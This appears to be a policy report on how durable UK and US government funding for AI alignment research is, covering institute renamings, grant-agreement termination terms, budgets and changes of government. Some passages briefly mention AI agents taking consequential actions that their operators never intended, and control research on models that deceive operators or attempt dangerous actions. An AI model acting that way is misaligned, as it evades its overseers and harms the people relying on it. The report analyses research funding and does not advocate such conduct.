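# How well state-backed AI alignment funding survives political and institutional change

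## What would it mean for government alignment funding to last?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable. Until about 2023, companies and charities paid for most of it. Since then, the UK, the US, Canada and Australia have set up public institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, and public money has begun to reach alignment researchers outside the institutes. Governments have already renamed two of the institutes, moved one out of its department and replaced the ministers in charge, while universities have been relying on the grants to hire people.

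In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, here the UK institute) grew while its alignment fund stalled, so whether the funding survived depends on which of the two is meant. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund that the institute leads, and promised a second round for the summer. By August the institute had posted a notice on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. In October HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Professional Security's *Budget comments* recorded the same sum in the Budget. This is twice the £60 million a year that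 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) had planned for the institute.

### What governments are paying for

*Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute's call for proposals, describes two kinds of project. Some look for ways to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it attempts them, which researchers usually call control. Others try to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Much of this work is computer science, but the fund also pays economists and cognitive scientists. The institute funds this work because it thinks that today's training methods are probably not good enough for more capable systems, and that small experiments already show signs of AI undermining its intended objectives.

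Governments became involved in AI safety after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the technology hard to ignore. The UK and the US both announced safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. When the Alignment Project followed in July 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave two reasons for it: national security, and the economic argument that people will not adopt systems they do not trust. It also quoted Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who called the field under-resourced. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area (and Transformer's own main funder), had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. That estimate supports Irving's view,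 and the £15 million public fund was large by comparison.

More recently, ministers have been able to cite incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators never intended, in cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had reported. The case for public spending looks stronger than it did in 2023, but neither security nor trust requires alignment research in particular. A minister can pursue both through testing or cyber defence, and the Treasury's description of the extra £120 million covers testing, research and technical standards without mentioning grants to outsiders.

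The sums cover different things, so adding them up would be misleading. An institute's budget pays for staff, computing and model testing as well as any grants, and the Alignment Project's total includes company money. Estimates also differ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), $10 million for fiscal 2026, while the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. The Australian figure comes from an opinion article, Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*.

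| Date | Funder or scheme | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announces its Safeguarded AI programme | £59m | Transformer |
| 14 Feb 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year planned to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| 5 Mar 2025 | UK institute opens its Challenge Fund for AI security research | £5m | UK government |
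| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes US CAISI | $10m a year | FedScoop |
| 30 July 2025 | UK institute launches the Alignment Project, with the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the backers | Over £15m | UK government |
| 20 Feb 2026 | Alignment Project makes its first awards, to 60 projects in 8 countries | £27m | UK government |
| By Feb 2026 | Australian AI Safety Institute backs the Alignment Project | A$30m over four years for the whole institute | Pearls and Irritations |
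| Oct 2026 | UK institute receives a Budget increase | £120m extra | HM Treasury |

### Institution, programme, award, topic

An institution has lasted if a body with staff, money and a remit that covers alignment is still at work, under whatever name. The sensible period to judge this over is one parliament or presidential term (up to five years in the UK, four in the US), because a new government can reorganise departments in its first week. Institutions can outlive the departments above them. In July 2026 the UK government divided all of DSIT's functions among other departments, three years after creating it, and moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*).

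A programme, meaning a named scheme with its own budget and calls for applications, has lasted if it opens another funded call. The natural period for judging this is the one covered by a spending review, which sets UK departments' budgets for several years ahead. The Alignment Project may turn out to have ended while the institution around it grew. It may also skip a year and come back, so a single missed round is weak evidence that it has ended.

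An award, meaning one grant to one recipient, lasts if the recipient gets all the money, on the agreed terms, up to the agreed end date. Alignment Project grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and research grants of that size usually run for one to three years. Closing a programme to new applicants does not by itself affect the grants it has already made. A funder may also cancel particular awards while still inviting applications for new ones.

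A research topic lasts if people keep working on it after the first award runs out, which normally takes follow-on funding, public or private. The right period for judging this is roughly a research career. The AI Security Institute describes one Alignment Project award that supports the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They are applying mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and information, to the control of advanced AI. Mechanism design is an old and well-supported field that would continue without the grant, but its application to AI might not. That application is the seeded topic, meaning the work that the funder's call started or enlarged.

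These time spans don't match. The budget that DSIT planned for the UK institute in 2025 runs for four years from 2026/27, about the length of one doctorate, but a topic needs several generations of students. Some changes are also easier to see than others. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million in a press release, while the change of plan for the second round appeared in a line on a website. Anyone who follows announcements will therefore learn much more about institutions than about awards or topics.

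### From the budget to the laboratory

Public money goes through several stages before it pays a researcher's salary, and politics can interrupt it at each one. In the UK, these stages are roughly as follows.

1. HM Treasury sets budgets in a spending review. The 2025 review, according to DSIT (2026), fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029-30. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) notes that this was the first multi-year research budget since 2022. A later review or Budget can reopen the figures.

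2. Parliament votes the money a year at a time, in very large totals. DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of capital for 2026-27, and its breakdown of that sum had no separate line for the UK institute. Members of Parliament therefore have little chance to vote for or against alignment research as such.

3. Ministers and officials divide the total. DSIT's plan of October 2025 gave the institute its £60 million a year to "maintain current operations", but DSIT described its figures as a guide. It kept the freedom to move money away from programmes that underspend or disappoint, and ministers could redeploy spare funds within the year.

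4. The institute decides how much to spend on outside grants and whether to open a call. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, so it sat inside the department and answered to ministers. ARIA, by contrast, is an arm's-length body, a publicly funded organisation whose award decisions ministers do not make.

5. The institute chooses projects and signs a grant agreement with each recipient, usually a university, which employs the researchers. From then on the wording of the agreement matters most, above all any right of termination for convenience, which lets a funder end an award without any fault by the recipient.

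The middle of this chain is probably the weakest part. Alignment grants are small enough to disappear when a government moves a few million pounds between programmes or doesn't open a funding call. Those decisions need no vote and may go unnoticed, whereas a cut in a spending review is public and invites opposition.

Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies, so it doesn't need Parliament's approval. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million, and at the launch Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Contributions like these can partly make up for a cut in public money, but only if the institute still runs a fund that can receive them.

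In the US, Congress permits a programme through an authorisation and funds it through a separate appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to write US CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, double the current amount. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has said the real need is closer to $100 million. Even if Congress enacts the bill, US CAISI will receive nothing extra until an appropriation follows.

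Congress passes appropriations yearly, and often late. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft bill for the Commerce Department and the science agencies is dated 12 November. That bill funds the National Science Foundation, the main federal supporter of university computer science (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*). When a fiscal year begins without an appropriation, agencies need a stopgap law to keep operating. Stopgaps generally hold spending near the previous year's level, which makes new work hard to fund. The executive branch then decides which awards to sign and which to keep.

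### Name, mandate, minister, party

A change of name is the mildest test of whether funding lasts. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported that when the UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work "won't change". Ministers would say that whether or not the work changed, so the evidence has to come from the grants that followed. The US body may since have changed its name again. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an item from a news aggregator, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

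A mandate states what a body is for. Changing it should affect what gets funded more than changing the body's name does, since officials have to justify each new funding call against the mandate. Both renamings of 2025 came with a new statement of purpose, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the mandate.

A change of ministers tests whether a programme depended on one patron. In July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, also of Labour, as prime minister. Burnham removed Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, but kept Narayan as AI minister and, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, gave the post a place at Cabinet for the first time. Keeping the responsible minister would have made this a mild test, but Burnham abolished DSIT on the same day. The Institute for Government, a think tank,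 expected more uncertainty and a loss of focus. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, saying that such a reorganisation takes 12 months. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. These were early predictions, and the institute did better in the October Budget than they might suggest. That does not refute Hogarth, because the people who know how to run a grant programme can leave even while its budget grows.

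A change of governing party is the hardest of the four tests, because the incoming party has no commitment to its predecessor's projects. The UK institute has passed this test. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. The Alignment Project hasn't faced a change of party, because it started a year into Labour's term. US CAISI was renamed but kept the same $10 million a year when Donald Trump's administration took over from Joe Biden's.

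In the US, alignment funding also depends on Congress, which controls appropriations whoever is president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms. They take over in January 2027, and the first appropriations they draft from the start will be those for fiscal 2028.

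## How firmly does a UK alignment grant commit the government?

A government-funded grant from the Alignment Project is a binding contract, but the government can end it with about six weeks' notice without giving a reason. If it does, under the example agreement that DSIT published for the fund, it must pay for work the university has already done and paid for, but very little else. Applicants for government money cannot negotiate the terms, according to AISI's *How to apply*, so the agreements universities signed are probably close to the published example. Other funders in the coalition may use their own terms.

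The text has several cross-references to a "paragraph 0" that doesn't exist, and a leftover drafting comment beside the clauses on default. The signed versions may not have these errors.

### Getting the money

DSIT will not allocate any money until the Treasury approves, unless it waives this condition in writing. The condition probably comes from the law behind the grant, section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers support research with the Treasury's consent, on whatever terms they consider appropriate. The agreement doesn't specify whether the Treasury approves the whole scheme once, which would make the condition a formality for a university, or approves each grant, which would give a second department a veto.

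After that, the university spends its own money and then claims it back. It has ten working days after the end of each month to submit a claim. DSIT has no deadline for approving the claim, but pays within 30 days of doing so. Before paying, DSIT must be satisfied that the university has done the work and settled the bills. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one payment in advance. Under its earlier Challenge Fund, AISI normally paid only at the end of a project, once it had approved a final report.

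The payment table in the example agreement has six rows, from Month 1 to Month 6, which suggests the department had grants of about six months in mind. A longer project would need more rows.

The government's financial year ends on 31 March. If a university still has money then that it received in advance and has neither spent nor committed, DSIT can ask for it back within 30 days. Few universities will have such money, since nearly all payments come in arrears. A more likely problem is that a project falls behind and reaches April with part of its grant unclaimed. No clause commits DSIT to carrying the unclaimed part into the next year.

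### Changing a grant without ending it

DSIT reviews each grant monthly. After a review it can raise or lower the grant for the rest of its term, end it, redefine the targets, or require the university to improve its performance. At any other time, it can also change the grant amount or the scope of the work without the university's signature by giving "reasonable written notice". The agreement doesn't define "reasonable".

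When a mandate changes, the government's power to change a grant may matter more than its right to terminate it. If the UK institute lost interest in one line of alignment theory, it could halve the grant, or ask the team to drop the theory and keep the experiments, and any published list would still count the award as active. The university could refuse only by withdrawing from the grant, which it may do on the same notice as the government.

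The Cabinet Office's guidance offers some protection. Under *Grant Agreements*, updated in September 2026, a department that wants to depart from the agreed terms because of a policy change should justify this and negotiate a revised agreement. But a department can decline to follow the guidance if it explains why, and a cut made under a clause the university has already accepted is arguably not a departure from the terms.

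Paragraph 23 of the agreement's first annex lets DSIT suspend payments, reduce or end the grant, or demand back everything it has paid if it considers the university at fault. The grounds include failing to start within three months and failing, in DSIT's opinion, to make satisfactory progress. They also include any employee of the university bringing the department into disrepute, which is a broad test for an employer of thousands of people. If DSIT thinks the university can put the fault right, DSIT must first give it a reasonable chance to do so.

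### Ending a grant without fault

Under the termination for convenience clause in the same paragraph, either side can end the agreement at any time with at least 30 working days' written notice. The shorter period was a deliberate choice, because the covering letter substitutes it for the "3 months" in the department's standard terms.

After DSIT gives notice, the ordinary rules on claims still apply until the end date. A university should therefore be able to recover:

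- eligible costs from before the notice that it has not yet claimed
- eligible costs during the notice period, as long as the team keeps working and the university pays the bills and claims on time

The university cannot recover salaries after the end date, redundancy pay or any other cost of dismissing staff. DSIT also accepts no liability for losses from termination. The university may also be unable to recover the cost of invoices it hasn't paid by the end date, because the agreement defines eligible expenditure as payments actually made. If it holds an advance, it must return the uncommitted part within 30 days of the notice, about 12 days before the notice period ends.

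A university that objects has few options. The agreement's dispute procedure excludes decisions to withhold funds or terminate, and DSIT is liable only for grant payments already due. The university could look for a second funder as insurance, but it needs DSIT's permission to accept match funding, which DSIT can refuse at its sole discretion. Researchers may at least charge the grant for time spent writing proposals for future research grants, if DSIT's grant manager classes the award as a government research grant.

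### Why four to six months?

The institute changed its advice on project length within two weeks. On 30 July 2025, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended 4 to 6 months for every project and offered to consider longer ones case by case. On 13 August, AISI's revised *Clarification Questions* (2025) kept that recommendation only for projects the institute funds directly, and recommended 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* was less flexible, ruling out capital spending for long-term use because projects would last "4 to 6 months only".

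One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables, and that it would accommodate later starts where possible, for example in March 2026 or in a future financial year. It was willing to pay doctoral students for work on a project, but did not intend to fund a full four-year PhD.

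The agreement doesn't give a reason for the short duration, and neither do AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* or the clarification and cost documents. The reason is probably the financial year. The institute planned to issue agreements from 5 November 2025, allow a week for signing and start projects within a further two weeks. A project on that timetable would begin in late November, just over four months before the financial year ends on 31 March. Another British funding call explicitly tied project length to the financial year. Under the *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024), projects could start from 1 September 2024 and had to be able to finish by 31 March 2025. Applicants could propose an extension for the following year, but funding for it wasn't guaranteed.

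The split between 4 to 6 months and 6 to 24 months also fits this explanation, since the companies and charities in the coalition don't have to follow the government's financial year. The fund also opened before DSIT had published its budget plan for the years after March 2026, which may have mattered too.

However, a six-month project that began in late November would run until late May, well past the end of the financial year. The agreement has clauses for grants that run into the next financial year, and the UK's research councils make longer commitments, also with Treasury money. So a department can make long grants, but the financial year makes them awkward when officials are unsure of next year's budget or don't want to commit it. This is probably part of the reason for the advised length of 4 to 6 months, but a wish for quick results in a fast-moving field would have led to the same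 advice.

The timetable slipped. A project that started when the government announced the first awards, in late February, could not have run for four months before 31 March. The awards averaged £450,000, which is a lot for a small team to spend in half a year, so many probably run longer than the institute advised.

### Comparison with other public grants

The Cabinet Office publishes a standard contract, the *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025), and strongly recommends that departments start from it. Most academics will be more familiar with the standard terms of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the UK's research councils. UKRI last updated these terms in April 2026.

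| | DSIT's alignment agreement | Cabinet Office model | UKRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice from the funder | 30 working days | Three months, or a shorter period in proportion to the grant | "Reasonable", with no fixed length |
| Costs payable after notice | Ordinary claims up to the end date | Reasonable costs up to the end date, if the department chooses | Unavoidable commitments, if UKRI agrees |
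| Cost of dismissing staff | Not payable | Not payable | Not payable |
| Routine review | Monthly | Yearly | Updates when UKRI asks |
| Unspent money | Repayable after 31 March, on request | Repayable after 31 March | Recovered at the end of the grant |

All of these funders can end a grant early. UKRI's *Meeting terms and conditions for funding* states that UKRI and its councils may terminate a grant at any time. UKRI can also change a grant's value to reflect government decisions about its own funding. The termination clause in an Alignment Project grant is similar to the one in a research council grant.

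The DSIT agreement is still the weakest of them on notice, though there is a reasonable case for a shorter period on short grants. Three months would be half of a six-month grant, and the Cabinet Office model itself allows notice in proportion to the length of the project. That case doesn't hold for a grant of 18 or 24 months, which would get the same 30 working days if DSIT used its standard form. The DSIT agreement may be slightly better than the model on paying for work already done. Under the model, the department decides whether to pay costs up to the end date, and how much. The DSIT agreement has no such clause, so the normal duty to pay valid claims should continue.

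Much of the text probably comes from a departmental template not written for alignment. DSIT's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot application grant funding agreement example* has the same format, a letter with annexes, though that scheme has a different purpose. Monthly review looks more like a choice made for this fund, because yearly review is the standard in the Cabinet Office model, and the UK Space Agency's *IBF Call 3 Grant Funding Agreement Template* keeps it.

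UKRI's terms are better suited to employing people. A project can start up to six months late without being shortened, and UKRI reimburses extra sick leave and parental leave costs that the grant can't cover. The DSIT agreement has no equivalent, and the Alignment Project's cost guidance excludes contingency costs. But the Alignment Project covers 100% of eligible costs, while UKRI pays only part of what a project costs the university. UKRI also bars universities from charging student costs to these grants.

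### What cancellation would cost one project

If a project costs £30,000 a month for 18 months, or £540,000 in total, and DSIT gives notice at the end of month six, the university will already have spent £180,000.

Thirty working days is six weeks if no public holidays intervene. At this rate, the university would spend about £41,500 in that time, so it would receive roughly £221,500 in total and lose £318,500. With three months' notice, it would spend £90,000 after the notice and lose £270,000, so the shorter notice costs this project about £48,500.

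The £41,500 is a maximum, because DSIT pays only for work the team does. If a researcher leaves for another job in the second week, the team can't claim for that person's time after that. DSIT could also reduce the grant under its separate power to change the amount, perhaps on shorter notice.

Employment contracts make things worse for the university. Suppose salaries are four-fifths of the cost and the researchers are entitled to three months' notice. The grant covers the first six weeks of notice, and the university has to pay the remaining seven weeks of salary, about £39,000, plus any redundancy pay. Under UKRI's terms, those seven weeks might count as an unavoidable commitment, but only if UKRI agreed.

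Cash flow is a further problem. The university submits a claim about two weeks after the month ends, and payment can take another 30 days after approval. Even if DSIT approves claims immediately, the university may be owed between £45,000 and £75,000 at any time, including when the notice arrives. It should get this money back. A large university can wait, but a small charity with the same grant might struggle to pay its staff.

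The termination clause matters much less for a six-month grant at the same monthly cost. If DSIT gave notice halfway through, £90,000 would remain, and the notice period would use up £41,500 of it. The department would save less than £50,000 and have a public row with a university, so it would do better to wait three months and let the grant expire. A short grant thus gives the government most of the freedom that a termination clause would, without anyone having to justify a cancellation.

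### Do funders use these clauses?

The DSIT agreement is a blank form, so it can't show whether the department has ever ended an alignment grant early. If it had, outsiders might not hear about it, because DSIT would give notice by letter to one university and nothing in the agreement requires either side to announce it.

British funders have come close to using such powers on a large scale. In March 2021, after ministers cut the overseas aid budget, UKRI told universities that its allocation for aid-funded research was about £120 million short of what it had already committed, and that it would consider reducing or terminating existing grants. The shortfall had nothing to do with how well the projects were going. The budget involved was much larger than the Alignment Project's, and the cut was unusually sharp, but the case shows that a British research funder will consider ending grants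 mid-project when its own budget falls. Universities therefore shouldn't assume that the clause will never be used. The risk is greatest for longer grants, because ending them would save the department the most.

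## Did the UK renaming and changes of government alter what was funded?

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers and two names, but only the renaming in February 2025 coincided with a clear shift in its grants, which moved toward alignment research. Before that, its first grant scheme funded research on how society copes with AI and excluded work on the models themselves. Less than six months after the renaming, alignment research had its own fund. The planned second phase of the earlier scheme seems never to have opened.

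### Grants under the old name

In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Conservative government said the institute would test AI systems in four areas: dangerous uses such as cybercrime, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Harm to society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Loss of control, which covers systems that deceive their operators or resist intervention, is the area closest to alignment.

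The institute's first grants dealt with harm to society. On 22 May 2024, six weeks before the Conservatives lost the general election, technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting institutions and infrastructure from the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of research on limiting fake images through the platforms that spread them rather than the models that make them.

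Labour opened the Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* noted that the new government had kept the £8.5 million and added a timetable. The scope stayed broad, and *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a guide for applicants, covered ten sectors, including schools, courts, banks and water supply. It mentioned bias in two of them, emergency services and transport.

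The guide also put "model-focused" work, such as training a model to be more factual, out of scope, though a project to help people recognise trustworthy content would qualify. A proposal for a new alignment training method would presumably have failed for the same reason. Researchers interested in control had slightly more options, because the guide invited work on monitoring AI agents in real time and on how agents behave as they become more aware of their situation.

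### The February 2025 mandate

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

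Excluding bias was a real change, since the 2023 remit had included it. Free speech had never been on the institute's list of things to test, although research on disinformation is closely related.

The announcement did not mention loss of control either. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be working on it. This was a fair reading of the press release, but it was soon out of date. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both. Kyle (2025) made the same point in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee.

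Kyle also maintained that the institute's work "won't change" and that its priorities had always been the same. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. They also fit poorly with Hogarth's comments four months earlier in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, where he welcomed the systemic grants as a way to study deepfakes and other risks to society.

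Kyle responded that DSIT dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, doubted that the government still had a plan for such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

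Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. Khlaaf (2025) warned that "under the banner of security" the government might give risky systems only superficial scrutiny, and called for testing to be kept separate from industry partnerships. DSIT had announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, complained in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the institute was focusing even more on narrow AI risks instead of promoting AI's uses.

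Khlaaf's criticism is mainly about how the institute tests models, and grant documents can't show whether it was right. They are more useful for checking Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change.

### What the next two calls invited

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, 19 days after the renaming, with £5 million. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The Alignment Project followed at the end of July.

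| | Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | Challenge Fund, March 2025 | Alignment Project, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Changes to models out of scope | One of four subjects | One of two central questions |
| Control | Monitoring of AI agents in scope | One of four subjects | The other central question |
| Effects on society | The whole scheme | One of four subjects, as "societal resilience" | Outside the central questions |
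| Bias | Mentioned for two sectors | Not among the four subjects | Outside the central questions |
| Money | £8.5m promised, up to £4m awarded | £5m | £27m in the first round |

Alignment, control and safeguards against misuse became named priorities in the institute's grants after the renaming. Research on society continued in a smaller role and was described differently. In 2024 the government had invited studies of education, the labour market and democratic debate, whereas in 2025 it wrote about failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, which are easier to present as security problems. The AI Security Institute still welcomed proposals on other topics relevant to safe and secure AI, so a labour economist could have applied, but would have had to work harder to explain why the project was relevant.

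The government also changed how it describes alignment. In the Alignment Project's agenda, the AI Security Institute says it wants to prevent actions that "pose risks to our collective security". Most descriptions of alignment are broader. A chatbot that flatters its users or gives some groups worse advice than others is not acting as its developers intend, but calling it a threat to collective security would be an exaggeration.

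In practice, the phrase probably excludes few alignment researchers. The agenda covers work from theory to experiments and is open to projects on problems it doesn't list. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its operators can help against both flattery and sabotage, so an applicant can often present the same work as addressing either problem. The wording matters more for research whose only purpose is to reduce bias.

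The renaming also coincided with changes in who could apply and who shaped the projects. The systemic grants required a UK-based leader but were open to businesses, and UKRI organised the peer review. The Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profits anywhere, and the institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants rework their proposals. The institute made the final decisions under both schemes, but under the Challenge Fund its researchers could also influence projects before the funding decision. That influence may have done as much for alignment as anything in the minister's speech.

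### The missing second phase

The first systemic grants were meant to be a trial. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) describes a plan to make about 20 exploratory awards and then invite "more substantial proposals". The first phase was worth £4 million, which left £4.5 million for later phases. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants, says the institute wanted to establish a field of research and would judge the first phase partly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. The institute did not explain how to get second-phase money, saying only that it would release more information later.

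The first phase went ahead. More than 300 teams applied, outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and the institute chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The institute announced the awards under its new name, but many plainly came from the old mandate. The Alan Turing Institute was funded to study disinformation during security incidents, and other awards covered AI risk training for union workers and the privacy problems of wearable devices. Another award went to a project on how AI systems should make hard choices, a topic close to alignment theory, led by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford.

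None of the 20 titles mentions bias, fairness or discrimination. The new mandate might explain this, but bias was a minor part of the call, and without the list of rejected applications it is impossible to tell whether anyone screened out proposals on bias. The government had also planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025, two weeks before it announced the new name. If the panel kept to that timetable, it chose the projects under the old mandate.

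The second phase probably never took place. When the institute announced the 20 awards, it discussed the results to come over the next 12 months but did not mention another call. It later stated on its grants page that the application window had closed. A more recent version of the page, copied by the listings site Granted AI, refers to the "first 20 projects", which might suggest that more were to come. But it lists only three grant programmes to date (the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project) and shows none as open to applications.

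The institute has not explained this publicly, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- The new mandate made a second round on the social effects of AI hard to justify.
- The Challenge Fund replaced it. At £5 million, that fund was about the size of the unspent £4.5 million, and societal resilience was one of its subjects. No published document connects the two sums, however.
- The first projects needed about a year to produce results, so a second phase that built on them would have been due in 2026. The institute had planned to reopen the Alignment Project that summer but later said a new round was unlikely that year, and the same pressures may have stopped the systemic grants.

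The first two reasons seem more likely to have mattered, because a funder that still wanted a second phase would normally have kept mentioning it during the first. Either way, the programme did not survive the renaming, although the 20 awards did. Researchers who had hoped for larger follow-on grants lost their expected source of funding, though no minister announced a cut.

### Did the new name protect alignment research or narrow it?

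Kyle may have made alignment politically safer to fund by dropping "safety" from the institute's name and bias from its remit. Days before the renaming, US vice president JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The UK joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and Meyer read the institute's new mission as part of an effort to move closer to Donald Trump's administration. An institute that kept both "safety" and bias would have been an easy target for that administration's allies. The £27 million that followed for alignment is consistent with this explanation.

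But there is little evidence that alignment needed the protection. Labour had already kept the institute for seven months under its old name. Officials had also probably chosen alignment as a priority before Kyle announced the new name, because they could hardly have designed the Challenge Fund, with its four research subjects and two-stage application process, in the 19 days that followed. A simpler explanation is that the institute's scientists wanted to fund alignment and ministers let them, although the name may still have helped with the Treasury or with foreign partners.

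The "collective security" wording and the exclusion of bias support the opposite reading, that the new name narrowed alignment research. An AI recruitment tool that marks down women's applications against its developer's wishes is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense. The institute now has little reason to fund work on such failures. However, the systemic grants had already excluded changes to models in 2024, so researchers trying to train these failures out of a model did not lose a grant scheme, but they also didn't gain one when other alignment researchers did.

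The renaming probably had a small effect on alignment and a larger one on social research about AI. Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change was wrong about the social research, and it understated the change in alignment, which went from out of scope to the institute's largest grant programme.

It is harder to say how much of the Challenge Fund went to alignment, because the government didn't divide the £5 million between the four subjects at launch. A list of priorities may therefore overstate what alignment researchers received. The Alignment Project doesn't have this problem because it set out to fund only alignment and control.

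### The institute's money from 2023 to 2026

When Rishi Sunak set up the institute, he promised to invest in safe AI "for the rest of the decade", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. He left office eight months later. A prime minister's promise doesn't bind the next government, or even the next spending review, so Labour could have closed the institute or let its budget shrink.

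Labour kept the institute going, with a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. In the June 2025 spending review, Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World reported, which was 12% of the £2 billion allocated to the government's AI plan.

Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Over four years, £240 million comes to £60 million a year, which is what DSIT later planned. Some accounts are misleading because they combine figures from different periods. An opinion column in Mint, for example, puts the £240 million beside an annual budget of about £66 million, which was the budget for the year before the settlement began. At that rate, the money would last just over three and a half years.

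The 2025 settlement therefore made a small cut to the annual budget, about 9%, and then held it flat. If inflation ran at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. A four-year budget still helps a lot when a body has to recruit scientists, and it was a firmer commitment than Sunak's. But if the word "security" in the new name was meant to attract money, it had not done so by the time of the settlement, four months after the renaming.

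The large increase came in October 2026, when a new chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. HM Treasury did not say what period this covered, although the same document said that new money for the AI Economics Institute would cover three years. If the UK institute spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it received everything in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million and would then fall back by two-thirds. Spreading the money over three years would suit research grants much better.

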